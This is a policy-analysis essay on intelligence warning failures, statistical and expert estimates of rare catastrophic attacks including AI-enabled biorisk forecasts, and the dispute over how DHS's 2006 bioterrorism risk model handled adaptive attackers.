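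Such exercises can add a neglected danger to the list, which is useful given how the CBRN exception arose. But in 2001 several offices had already thought of the danger; no one was responsible for it, and there were no indicators or plan for it. On Iraq, officials had imagined many weapons and needed to consider that there might be none. An organisation that imagines only new threats becomes less likely to miss a real one but more likely to raise a false alarm.

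In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable, and he doubted that any reform could eliminate both missed warnings and false alarms. Evidence on the hardest questions is ambiguous, so people interpret it according to what they already expect, and busy leaders do this at least as much as analysts. Most remedies also create new problems. A more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, and officials then learn to ignore it. A permanent devil's advocate soon becomes a formality. Betts therefore expected only modest gains from reform and thought governments should prepare to withstand surprise.

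His argument explains the move from underestimating Iraq in 1991 to overestimating it in 2002 better than any account based on lazy analysts. The WMD Commission accepted that nobody can prevent surprise completely, yet it made 74 recommendations. These positions are compatible because a particular failure could be avoidable even though some failures will happen. Withholding doubts about Curveball and marking an urgent search "Routine" were both avoidable.

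In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, compared disasters such as Pearl Harbor with attacks that intelligence had helped to defeat, including many terrorist plots. He found that general strategic warnings were common before the disasters but rarely led to action. Prevention usually required a precise tactical warning about a particular attack, and officials who were receptive to it. Before the US victory at Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor, codebreakers told Admiral Chester Nimitz where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would strike, and he believed them.

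The summer of 2001 fits Dahl's account closely. The US government closed an embassy when a threat named it, but did almost nothing about vague threats at home from the same enemy. The Iraq case fits less well. Officials were receptive, and the intelligence could sound precise. For example, the British dossier claimed that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes. Dahl explains what turns a true warning into action, but a false warning with enough detail can also lead officials to act.

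His emphasis on tactical warning also has limits for rare catastrophic attacks. A precise warning of a lone attacker's plan may never come, and a late tip leaves too little time to develop vaccines or build laboratory capacity. Strategic warning affects whether anyone recognises tactical warning. The Arizona report, for example, meant little to officials who had not decided to look for flight training.

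### Signs of drift

An organisation that is about to miss an attack tends to issue warnings that change nothing. On 2 July 2001 the FBI asked other agencies and local police to "exercise extreme vigilance", but suggested no specific action to prevent an attack. An organisation can check for this problem by taking its last ten warnings and asking who did something differently because of each. It is also a bad sign when people dismiss a scenario because of an untested belief about what the enemy wants, as the FAA's analysts did, or when the main assessment stays the same despite important new intelligence. The 1997 estimate, for example, did not discuss recent information that bin Laden led his own terrorist group.

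An organisation heading for a false alarm shows different signs in its paperwork. Confidence holds steady or rises without new evidence, as it did over plague, and a large number of reports turns out to come from a few sources. Doubts also disappear as a judgement passes from internal assessments to public documents. British assessments expressed uncertainty about the purpose of some aluminium tubes that Iraq had sought, but the dossier left out that the tubes would need substantial re-engineering for nuclear use. Specialists who object, as Jones did, may be unable to see the evidence against their objections.

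People who have just missed a warning will probably overcorrect, so the years after a miss are a good time to look for false alarms.

The hardest sign to notice is that no result could change the conclusion. In Iraq, analysts took even a failure to find weapons as a sign that Saddam had hidden them well. An AI developer could reason the same way about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that dismisses every reassuring test as too weak is drifting towards a false alarm, and one that dismisses every worrying test because a real attacker would fail anyway is drifting towards a miss. Either objection may be correct in a given case, so the developer should write down before testing which results would change its mind.

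## Estimating the likelihood of an attack with few precedents

A developer that decides in advance which test results would change its estimate of an attack's likelihood needs an initial estimate. For ordinary terrorism, that estimate can come from counting past attacks. For an attack that has happened once or never, estimators either extrapolate from smaller attacks or ask experts.

### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

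Adult heights cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else. Deaths in terrorist attacks do not follow this pattern. Most deadly attacks kill a few people, and a very small number kill hundreds or thousands. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average. One example is the power law:

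Pr(x) ∝ x^−α

Here x is the number of deaths and α sets how quickly the probability falls as x grows. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) gives α as about 2.4 for attacks that killed at least ten people. With that value, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer.

Clauset and Woodard wanted to know whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical freak. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 and removed the New York attack, which they counted as 2,749 deaths. The largest attack left was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They then followed four steps:

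1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the record at random, so that some attacks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit a curve to the deadlier attacks in that sample.
3. Use the curve to calculate the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

The answer depended on the type of curve and on where its tail began.

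| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, tail starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, start of tail estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |

Under the third curve, any one deadly attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being so large, and the chance of at least one that large among 13,274 attacks was 30%.

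The range is wide because the curves are nearly the same for attacks that have happened but separate beyond 500 deaths, where there are no data to choose between them. Statistical tests could not show which curve was right. Clauset and Woodard did not average the results because an average can hide this uncertainty. Their estimate rose to 56%, above their headline range of 11–35%, when they fitted separate curves for different weapons and combined them. All of these figures support their main conclusion, that an attack of this size was not a freak event, but they are much less useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing the next one.

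The method also treats attack sizes as independent draws from a fixed distribution. This fits an adaptive adversary poorly, because one huge attack changes defences and what other groups attempt. The journal's *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) noted that other statisticians had questioned the assumption. Clauset and Woodard agreed it would be foolish to believe it in a strong sense, but argued that it held well enough for the whole world over several decades.

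The forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended heavily on the assumed number of deadly terrorist attacks a year. With about 400, the chance of another attack as large was 4–12%. With 2,000, the level of 2007, it was 19–46%, and with 10,000 it was 64–94%. No single attack killed that many people in those ten years, which is compatible with all but the highest of these figures.

The method has little data on biological weapons. The database contains few chemical or biological attacks of any size, so attacks with explosives, fire and guns largely determine the result. A curve fitted mostly to bombings contains no information about how far a contagious disease would spread, or about technologies that did not exist when the attacks took place.

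### Two forecasts that have expired

The alternative is expert elicitation, which at its simplest is a questionnaire. In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent one to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published these estimates:

| Type of attack | Five years: median | Five years: average | Ten years: median | Ten years: average |
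|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar suggested that the combined risk of some such attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten.

The experts disagreed widely. For a major biological attack within ten years, three of the 79 who answered put the chance below 4%, while four put it at 97% or more. For a chemical attack, three said 0% and three said 100%. A few very high answers pulled most of the averages well above the medians. The median estimate for a chemical attack did not rise when the period doubled, which suggests that some experts were expressing general concern more than calculating a probability.

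Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Most respondents had spent their careers on these dangers, and 79% of respondents thought their own country spent too little on preventing the spread of such weapons, while none thought it spent too much. They may have been right, but a group chosen this way could easily overestimate the risk. Later users of the survey sometimes left out the context. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory, traced citations of the survey and quotes a 2005 paper that presented the averages as chances of an attack on the United States. The nuclear question was about an attack anywhere in the world, and the other three didn't specify a country.

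Three years later, the congressional Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism made a similar forecast in words. In *World at Risk* (2008), it judged that terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively. It also judged that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The commission (2010) repeated the forecast to President Barack Obama. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, criticised the prediction, according to the Arms Control Association.

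Both deadlines have passed without a nuclear attack, a dirty bomb that affected much of a city, or a biological attack with numerous deaths. About a year before Lugar's five-year period ended, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that the world had so far avoided the worst cases. The chemical forecast is harder to judge because Al Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs killed people in 2007, though mainly by blast, and the survey did not define "major" or "numerous". The commission's wording was even looser and set no minimum number of deaths. Read literally, it might cover the ricin letters sent to Obama in 2013, though the commission plainly meant something much larger.

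### What one outcome can show

A decade without a catastrophic attack does not prove these forecasts wrong. Friedman (2025) points out in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses it may have judged badly or may have been unlucky. The usual test is to collect many 70% judgements and check whether about 70% of them came true, but one decade and one kind of catastrophe provide too few outcomes for that.

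A decade without an attack is some evidence about the forecasts, and its strength depends on how extreme the forecast was. If the ten-year chance of any such attack was 70%, as Lugar suggested, there was a 30% chance of seeing none. If the true figure was 10%, that chance was 90%. The outcome therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of three, which is a reason to trust it more but is not conclusive. The evidence is weaker for the median biological estimate of 20%, since a decade without an attack was the most likely result anyway. It is strong evidence against the experts who answered 97% or more, and it refutes anyone who said 100%.

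The commission's failed forecast adds little evidence beyond Lugar's, because the two covered some of the same years. The commission also predicted an attack only if the world failed to act decisively. If no attack happened, it could say that the world had acted decisively enough, and nobody could show otherwise without an agreed test of "decisively". Forecasters who want to guide spending should specify what action would lower the probability of an attack, and by how much.

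### Estimates for biological risk from AI

More recent projects collect expert estimates more carefully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see what the rest of the group said and can then revise their own. Each expert gives a best guess and an interval around it, a format meant to reduce overconfidence. Such estimates can also supply the probabilities in event-tree models, which break an attack into steps.

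Better procedures do not make up for missing data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can check their intuitions against decades of recorded incidents. But it puts the base rate of attempted sophisticated modern biological attacks at effectively zero, so experts in biology have to reason about events that have not occurred. Some modellers have also tried using language models as simulated experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports interest in this approach, but also concern that little evidence supports it. Human expert groups disagree on these questions, so their answers are not a reliable check on simulated ones.

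The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) was the largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons at the time. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

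Most participants did not expect AI to pass that test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists by April 2025, so the experts had badly misjudged the part of the study that could be checked. In another scenario, where AI let half of non-experts produce a live influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI models had stronger safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory.

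A follow-up survey gives reason to doubt that the experts' estimate should now be 1.5%, as the test result implies at face value. After o3 had matched the virologists on the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the same institute. The median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the two panels were different, but people may expect a breakthrough to have larger effects when it is still distant than once it has arrived.

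The forecasts also varied very widely around the median. In the follow-up, a quarter of forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. They then learned that a laboratory trial had found no significant benefit to novices from AI. Among those who answered again, the median slipped to 0.2% and the spread narrowed. By then they had also seen one another's forecasts, so the spread may have narrowed partly because people moved towards the group.

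All of these figures cover more than terrorism. The follow-up defined "human-caused" to include laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. The chance of a terrorist attack on this scale must be lower than the total, but the survey does not show by how much.

### From one year to ten

Planners who buy vaccines or build laboratories need to know the risk over a longer period than a year. If the chance in each year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one outbreak in ten years is:

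1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

For the median of 0.3%, p is 0.003. The chance of getting through ten years without an outbreak is 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%, which leaves a 3% chance of at least one. The same sum for the other published figures gives:

| Estimate | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, follow-up | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Median, both surveys | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Upper quartile, follow-up | 1% | 9.6% |
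| Median in 2025 if AI matched the virologists | 1.5% | 14.0% |

The forecasters' lower-quartile estimate of the ten-year risk was 1 in 2,000, and their upper-quartile estimate was almost 1 in 10, about 190 times higher. Half of them gave estimates outside that range. If every such outbreak killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 5 deaths a year at the lower quartile and about 1,000 at the upper. A precaution that is well worth its cost at the upper estimate could therefore be a waste of money at the lower one.

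The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same each year, although the forecasters were asked only about 2028. If the risk were 0.3% a year for five years and 1.5% a year for the next five, the ten-year chance would be 8.7%. That would nearly triple the median, though the disagreement among the forecasters matters more.

Applying the formula in reverse converts the older forecasts to annual probabilities. Lugar's median of 20% over ten years for a biological attack is about 2.2% a year. The commission's forecast of more than 50% over five years implies at least 13% a year. Both are far above 0.3%, partly because their threshold for what counted as an attack was much lower.

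### Probabilities in words

Intelligence agencies usually express likelihood in words, which readers can easily misunderstand. In 1961, US military reviewers thought a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President John F. Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the phrase thought people would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

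British analysts now use a "probability yardstick" that ties each phrase to a range. "Highly likely" means roughly 80–90%, "unlikely" roughly 25–35%, and "remote chance" anything up to about 5%. The yardstick would have prevented Kennedy's misunderstanding, but it is too coarse for rare catastrophes. Annual chances of 1 in 25 and 1 in 100,000 both count as a "remote chance". The same label covers every annual estimate between the two quartiles of the follow-up survey, even though the highest is 200 times the lowest. The National Risk Register, which has to rank unlikely disasters against one another, uses separate likelihood bands.

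### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Researchers can check analysts' forecasts when the analysts attach numerical probabilities to them. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had recorded probabilities in internal drafts but left them out of the finished reports. In 94% of cases, they gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, as events they called likely happened more often than they had estimated. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* found the same pattern in a larger set of 2,013 forecasts.

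Friedman, by contrast, found that officials were overconfident. He collected 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. More than two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to everything.

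The difference probably comes mostly from how people made the judgements. The officials Friedman surveyed answered quick questions on many subjects, while specialists wrote the Canadian forecasts and their managers reviewed them. Smaller studies of official assessments have had mixed results. In Friedman's summary, 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first and improved over time, while 99 forecasts on a range of subjects were poorly calibrated overall. Careful analysis can evidently produce good forecasts, but an official's first reaction to a frightening scenario deserves much less trust.

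Neither result shows much about forecasting rare attacks. Mandel and Barnes's published statistics imply that either about 40% or about 60% of the events in their sample happened. Accuracy on those questions is no evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. The Canadian scale could not have recorded the difference, because it had no step between zero and 1 in 10.

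The Brier score, the usual measure of forecast accuracy, barely distinguishes a small chance of an attack from no chance at all. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose an attack has a true chance of 1% a year. In the long run, a forecaster who always says 1% will average 0.0099, and one who always says zero will average 0.0100. The scores differ by only 0.0001, even though the second forecaster wrongly rules out an attack that planners need to prepare for.

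Corrections that improve ordinary forecasts can distort estimates of rare attacks. The officials in Friedman's study would have been more accurate if they had moved their answers towards 50%, but moving an estimate of 0.3% to just 5% would multiply the estimated risk by about 17. Mandel and Barnes improved the Canadian forecasts as a whole by making them more extreme, which included changing 1 in 10 to zero. They warned against using the same adjustment elsewhere without first studying the forecasts to be adjusted. Changing a 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophic attack to zero would remove the risk from the assessment.

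Forecasters can at least be tested on related questions that have answers. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, even though the virologists knew the most about the work, but the groups were small. The 15 most accurate people gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full panel. Even in this group, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference.

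## Modelling attackers who adapt to defences

An estimate of an attack's likelihood can go out of date as soon as a government acts on it, because attackers may switch to another weapon. In 2006 DHS finished a large computer model to help the government choose its defences against biological attacks. Two years later, a committee of scientists advised DHS not to base decisions on the results until it had corrected the model. DHS and the committee disagreed mainly over whether fixed probabilities can describe an enemy who watches the defences and adapts to them.

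### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006

A presidential directive of April 2004 required DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research, planning and preparedness. DHS gave the work to the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor. The first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment covered 28 biological agents. Officials had asked for groups of agents ranked by risk so that they could look for gaps in the country's defences. Britain's risk register, by contrast, compares scenarios for whole emergencies.

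The assessment used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an event into steps, gives each a probability and combines them with estimated consequences. American nuclear regulators had used the method since the 1970s to study reactor accidents, which are too rare for ordinary statistics.

The steps form an event tree. Washburn (2007), in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, explains that one can imagine starting at the root, picking a branch at random at each fork and continuing until the path ends in a consequence, such as a number of deaths. Each complete path is a scenario. Its probability is the product of the probabilities along it, and the total risk is the sum over all scenarios:

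risk = Σ (probability of scenario × consequence of scenario)

Suppose the authorities have a 60% chance of stopping a plot. If they fail, there is a 75% chance of a quick medical response, with 100 deaths, and a 25% chance of a slow one, with 1,000. The quick response has an overall probability of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and contributes 30 expected deaths. The slow one has a probability of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and contributes 100. The expected toll is therefore 130 deaths, most of them from the slow response, even though it is less likely.

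The DHS tree had 17 stages, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. Some stages represented terrorists' decisions, and others represented defenders' chances to detect or stop them. A single biological agent could in theory have 350 million paths, but many ended early, and the largest tree had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more. Each one added only a few millionths of an expected death to the agent's risk, which was the sum over many scenarios.

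Experts estimated most of the probabilities. Because they gave ranges as well as best guesses, the computer sampled 500 versions of each agent's tree and calculated the results for all of them. The analysts then weighted each agent by the probability that terrorists would choose it.

Finally, they normalised the results by dividing each one by the total risk, so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. The resulting ranking had no units. A score of 0.2 meant that an agent accounted for a fifth of the total, but readers could not tell whether the total was ten expected deaths or ten thousand.

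### What the reviewers objected to

DHS asked for an independent review from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The council's committee began work in August 2006 and published its final report in 2008. The committee mainly objected that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like the failure of a valve in a reactor.

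The probability that terrorists would choose an agent stayed fixed even when estimates of the harm it could do changed. If new research showed that one of the 28 agents was far more dangerous than anyone had thought, its estimated consequences would rise, but the modelled chance of terrorists choosing it would stay the same. Nor would that chance change if the government bought an effective treatment. The committee thought that for decisions this complex, the analysis should produce the probability of an attacker's choice rather than take it from experts at the start.

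Parnell, Borio and other committee members made the case more simply in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) by imagining the model in use before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and to the use of aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

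This analogy is weaker than the committee's main argument. Any precisely described attack is improbable, whether or not an intelligent enemy plans it, and an event tree accounts for this by adding up the probabilities of the different scenarios. A low total would have been wrong only if the experts' probabilities were too low. The more serious fault was that the tree's probabilities would have stayed the same after airlines strengthened cockpit doors.

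The committee also found the model needlessly complex. Experts had to give a range for each probability, although the average was enough to calculate the overall distribution of deaths. For example, an expert who thinks 10% and 30% are equally likely has the same effect on that calculation as one who answers 20%. The model of how diseases spread also needed more detailed data than anyone had, which gave its results a false appearance of precision.

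Officials could do little with the results. The software was slow and only its creators could run it, so officials could not quickly compare defences. Normalisation also hid any improvement that applied equally to every agent. The committee imagined new detectors and quarantine measures that cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. The numbers in the published ranking would not have changed, because each agent's share of the total would have stayed the same.

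The committee made 13 recommendations, including simpler models, results in real units and new ways to represent intelligent adversaries. It unanimously concluded that the country needed a better assessment. The committee said DHS should not use the model as a basis for decisions, or extend it to chemical and radioactive weapons, until the faults were corrected. It also said an independent panel of senior specialists should oversee the corrections.

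### The department's reply

DHS, which had already seen a draft, objected strongly. DHS (2008) accepted many of the suggestions for later editions but saw no reason to discard the existing one. The committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it had changed its mind after reading the full assessment, but DHS said it had sent copies to the chair and another leading member months before the interim report came out.

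DHS said that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims, and the likely consequences of their choices, when estimating the probabilities. One committee member had argued at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. The original probabilities could then reflect an intelligent enemy, but this argument does not explain how they would change when the government bought a new defence, which was the kind of decision the assessment was supposed to guide.

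DHS also had a second ranking, from a simpler method that scored agents against several criteria. It confirmed 75–80% of the priorities in the main assessment, which suggests that most of the ranking did not depend on the complicated event tree. But both rankings were made under the same defences, so comparing them shows little about how attackers would react if the defences changed.

DHS found only one real mathematical mistake among those the committee alleged, in the formula for the average number of successful attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. If each further attack had a 90% chance of success, the correct average was 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. The formula in the 2006 report gave 1.25, and an attempted correction gave 91. DHS replied that the mistake had no effect on the published results because normalisation cancelled it out. That was true, but normalisation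 would also have cancelled out a real change of the same kind.

DHS had stronger replies to some of the other criticisms. White House officials had asked for relative risks, which are enough for deciding which of two agents deserves attention first, but not for deciding how much to spend on biodefence as a whole. The ranges that the committee wanted to drop showed leaders how uncertain the ranking was. DHS argued that without them, readers would have treated a list from 1 to 28 as reliable. It also said that the committee had criticised a disease model proposed for 2008, whereas the 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents.

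DHS also commissioned a defence of probabilistic methods from Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California. In a letter that DHS (2008) attached to its reply, they said they had polled seven prominent risk analysts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees were useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods alone and wanted to add others without abandoning probabilities.

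The poll was weak evidence about the assessment itself, because the seven respondents answered questions about the method in general and were not necessarily familiar with the assessment. The poll also left less disagreement than the tone of the exchange implied, because the committee had recommended that DHS explore other models "in addition to using event trees".

In an accompanying note, Ezell and von Winterfeldt argued that all probabilities depend on what people know at the time. Analysts can therefore estimate the chance of each attack given current defences and what they know of terrorists' aims and abilities. Analysts find it easier to judge which of two attacks is more likely than to put a figure on either. But Ezell and von Winterfeldt accepted that analysts must redo these estimates whenever the defences change.

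Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues developed the case in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). One of the colleagues, Steve Bennett, had managed the assessment for DHS. The paper concluded that no single method was likely to be enough. Probabilities remained useful for comparing a very wide range of possible attacks, and decision models could help with particular choices.

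### Letting the attacker choose second

Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, developed one of its alternatives with two colleagues at the US Military Academy. In their defender-attacker-defender model, each side acts in turn:

1. The defender chooses which defences to buy.
2. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack that best serves its aims.
3. The defender responds with whatever it has already bought.

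If the attacker's aim is to cause as much harm as possible, the defender's problem is:

min_d max_a min_m D(d, a, m)

Here D is the expected damage, d the defence, a the attack and m the response. The defender picks the defence that minimises expected damage, given that the attacker will then choose the most damaging attack still available and the defender will respond as well as it can. A decision tree can represent the same sequence. Besides the chance forks found in an event tree, it has forks where the attacker or defender chooses the branch that best serves their own purposes.

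In a hypothetical example, an attacker can choose between two options, A and B. Allowing for the chance of failure, an attack using A would kill 1,000 people on average and one using B would kill 600. Experts think an attacker has a 20% chance of choosing A and an 80% chance of choosing B. The government can buy a defence against either option, which would cut that option's expected deaths by 90%.

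| Defence bought | Expected deaths with fixed probabilities | Expected deaths if the attacker picks the worst option left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 680 | 1,000 |
| Against A only | 500 | 600 |
| Against B only | 248 | 1,000 |
| Against both | 68 | 100 |

B is the larger risk when probabilities are fixed, accounting for 480 of the 680 expected deaths, but A ranks first and the total is higher when the attacker wants to do the most harm. Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009), a summary of the study by Parnell, Smith and Moxley, also reports that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking and may understate the risk.

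The value of each defence changes even more. With fixed probabilities, the defence against B looks far better, saving 432 lives to the other's 180. If the attacker always picks the deadliest attack still available, the defence against B saves nobody on its own, because the attacker would choose A anyway. The defence against A saves 400, because the attacker switches to B. Adding the defence against B then saves another 500. Ranking defences one at a time would miss this, so officials have to compare whole sets of them.

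The value of defending A also depends on whether the attacker knows about the defence. If it does not know, it still chooses A and kills 100 people instead of switching to B and killing 600. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* argues that a government cannot effectively hide its largest investments but may be able to keep secret how well its response would work. But a visible defence might persuade someone not to attack at all. The table omits that benefit because it assumes that an attack takes place.

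The committee also applied game theory to defences that several organisations share. An airline or company may see little point in paying for security if others leave the same network vulnerable. Everyone can then end up unprotected, even though they would all be safer if each had paid. AI developers could face a similar problem. A safeguard on one company's model protects less if a would-be attacker can get the same help from another company's unprotected model, so counting the requests the first company refuses would overstate the protection.

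### What the alternative has to assume

Analysts using Parnell's model don't have to estimate the probability of the attacker's choice, but they do have to assume what the attacker wants. The committee cited an al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that the group sought the greatest possible damage, and conceded that other terrorists might have different priorities. A model that counts only deaths leaves out the caution that makes most terrorists stick to guns and bombs, and analysts can add such motives only if they know about them.

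The model also assumes that the attacker knows how much harm each option would do. DHS considered this unrealistic, because even the US government, after a decade of work on consequence models, could not always predict the effects of a biological attack. A terrorist's choice depends on what they believe will happen, so a realistic model would need data on those beliefs. Beliefs are harder to discover than actions, which intelligence agencies already struggle to follow.

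A defence can increase deaths if the attacker holds mistaken beliefs. Suppose the attacker in the example wrongly believes that A would kill only 500 people. With no defence, the attacker chooses B and kills 600. If the government visibly protects people against B alone, the attacker switches to A and kills 1,000. Yet this defence would have looked like the better purchase if the probability of each attack were assumed to be fixed.

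The committee's best answer to these objections was that its approach limits the damage even when its assumptions about the attacker are wrong. In the example, buying the defence against A keeps expected deaths to 600 or fewer whichever option the attacker picks, even if the attacker has other aims or poor information. The National Academies therefore described one of the alternative models as prescriptive, meaning that it is used to identify prudent investments, whereas the 2006 assessment was meant to describe what would happen.

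Defending against A guarantees a lower worst case, but it could lead to more deaths on average. If the experts were right that 80% of attackers would choose B whatever the government did, it would leave 500 expected deaths, compared with 248 for defending against B. Whether officials should accept 252 more deaths on average for a lower worst case depends on how much they trust the 80% estimate. They have good reason to distrust it when the attack has almost no precedents and the defence will be public knowledge.

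Both kinds of model also depend on the same consequence estimates. If A would kill 500 people rather than 1,000, an attacker who wanted the most deaths would choose B, and the other defence would come out best in the model. The committee's third proposal therefore drew many random sets of consequences and counted how often each decision came out best. Officials could then see when two options were nearly equal, instead of trusting a narrow lead based on one set of averages.

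None of the committee's alternatives shows how likely an attack is. The committee considered estimates of how often terrorists would attack a distraction, and wanted DHS to remove the stage that produced them. This makes sense for choosing between two biodefence measures, because the same chance of an attack applies to both, provided that neither deters attackers. But an official choosing between a vaccine and flood barriers still needs to know how likely an attack is. The 1,000 deaths in the table amount to an expected 10 a year if the yearly chance of an attack is 1%, and one every ten years if it is 0.01%.

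### Probabilities that change with the defence

*Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (Garcia and von Winterfeldt, 2016) combines the two approaches. It assumes that the defender chooses the best available option but does not assume the same of the attacker. Instead, experts estimate how likely the attacker is to make each choice, given the defences in place. This applies the rule in von Winterfeldt's earlier note that new defences require new probabilities.

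In the example, experts might think that visible protection against B would raise the chance of the attacker choosing A from 20% to 50%. Expected deaths would then be 530, so the defence would save 150 lives instead of 432. They might also think that protection against A would lower the chance of the attacker choosing A to 10%. Expected deaths would then be 550, a saving of 130 lives. Protecting against B would therefore have only a small advantage over protecting against A, even though half of attackers would still not choose the most harmful option when B is protected.

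This approach seems the most sensible for biological attacks, because it allows for an attacker who adapts without assuming one who calculates perfectly. But it demands much more of the experts, since ten possible defences can form 1,024 combinations and nobody can give careful probabilities for all of them. Analysts would have to limit the exercise to a few realistic combinations, and check whether their recommendation still holds if attackers switch more readily than the experts expect.

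### What became of the assessments

DHS kept producing its assessments. The 2008 edition added economic, environmental and agricultural losses, as the committee had suggested, but Parnell and colleagues thought none of the edition's changes would alter the committee's findings about the method. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had noted that a second presidential directive, from January 2007, required an integrated assessment of all CBRN threats by July 2008. DHS therefore had to widen the programme just as its reviewers were advising it to fix the biological part first. It later produced integrated terrorism assessments and in 2011 used one in a broader comparison of national risks.

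The assessments had little visible effect on planning. *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 CBRN risk assessments since 2004. Of the 12 CBRN response plans GAO identified, the assessments directly informed two and indirectly informed another seven. Planners for the first two considered the assessments more accurate than the department's earlier assumptions. This was limited influence for a programme meant to guide preparedness, although a response plan can be sound without a formal risk model. The year before, GAO had found that DHS and the health department worked together on the assessments without written procedures for developing them.

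Responsibility within DHS has also been unstable. Bennett was managing the programme from the department's science directorate when he presented it in *WMD Terrorism Risk Assessment in DHS Science & Technology* (2008). DHS later created a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which took over work from several earlier bodies. In 2022, GAO's *Combating Terrorism* found that this office had not completed or continued important assessments of gaps in the country's capabilities. By March 2024 GAO saw progress, but the office still had problems, including poor morale.

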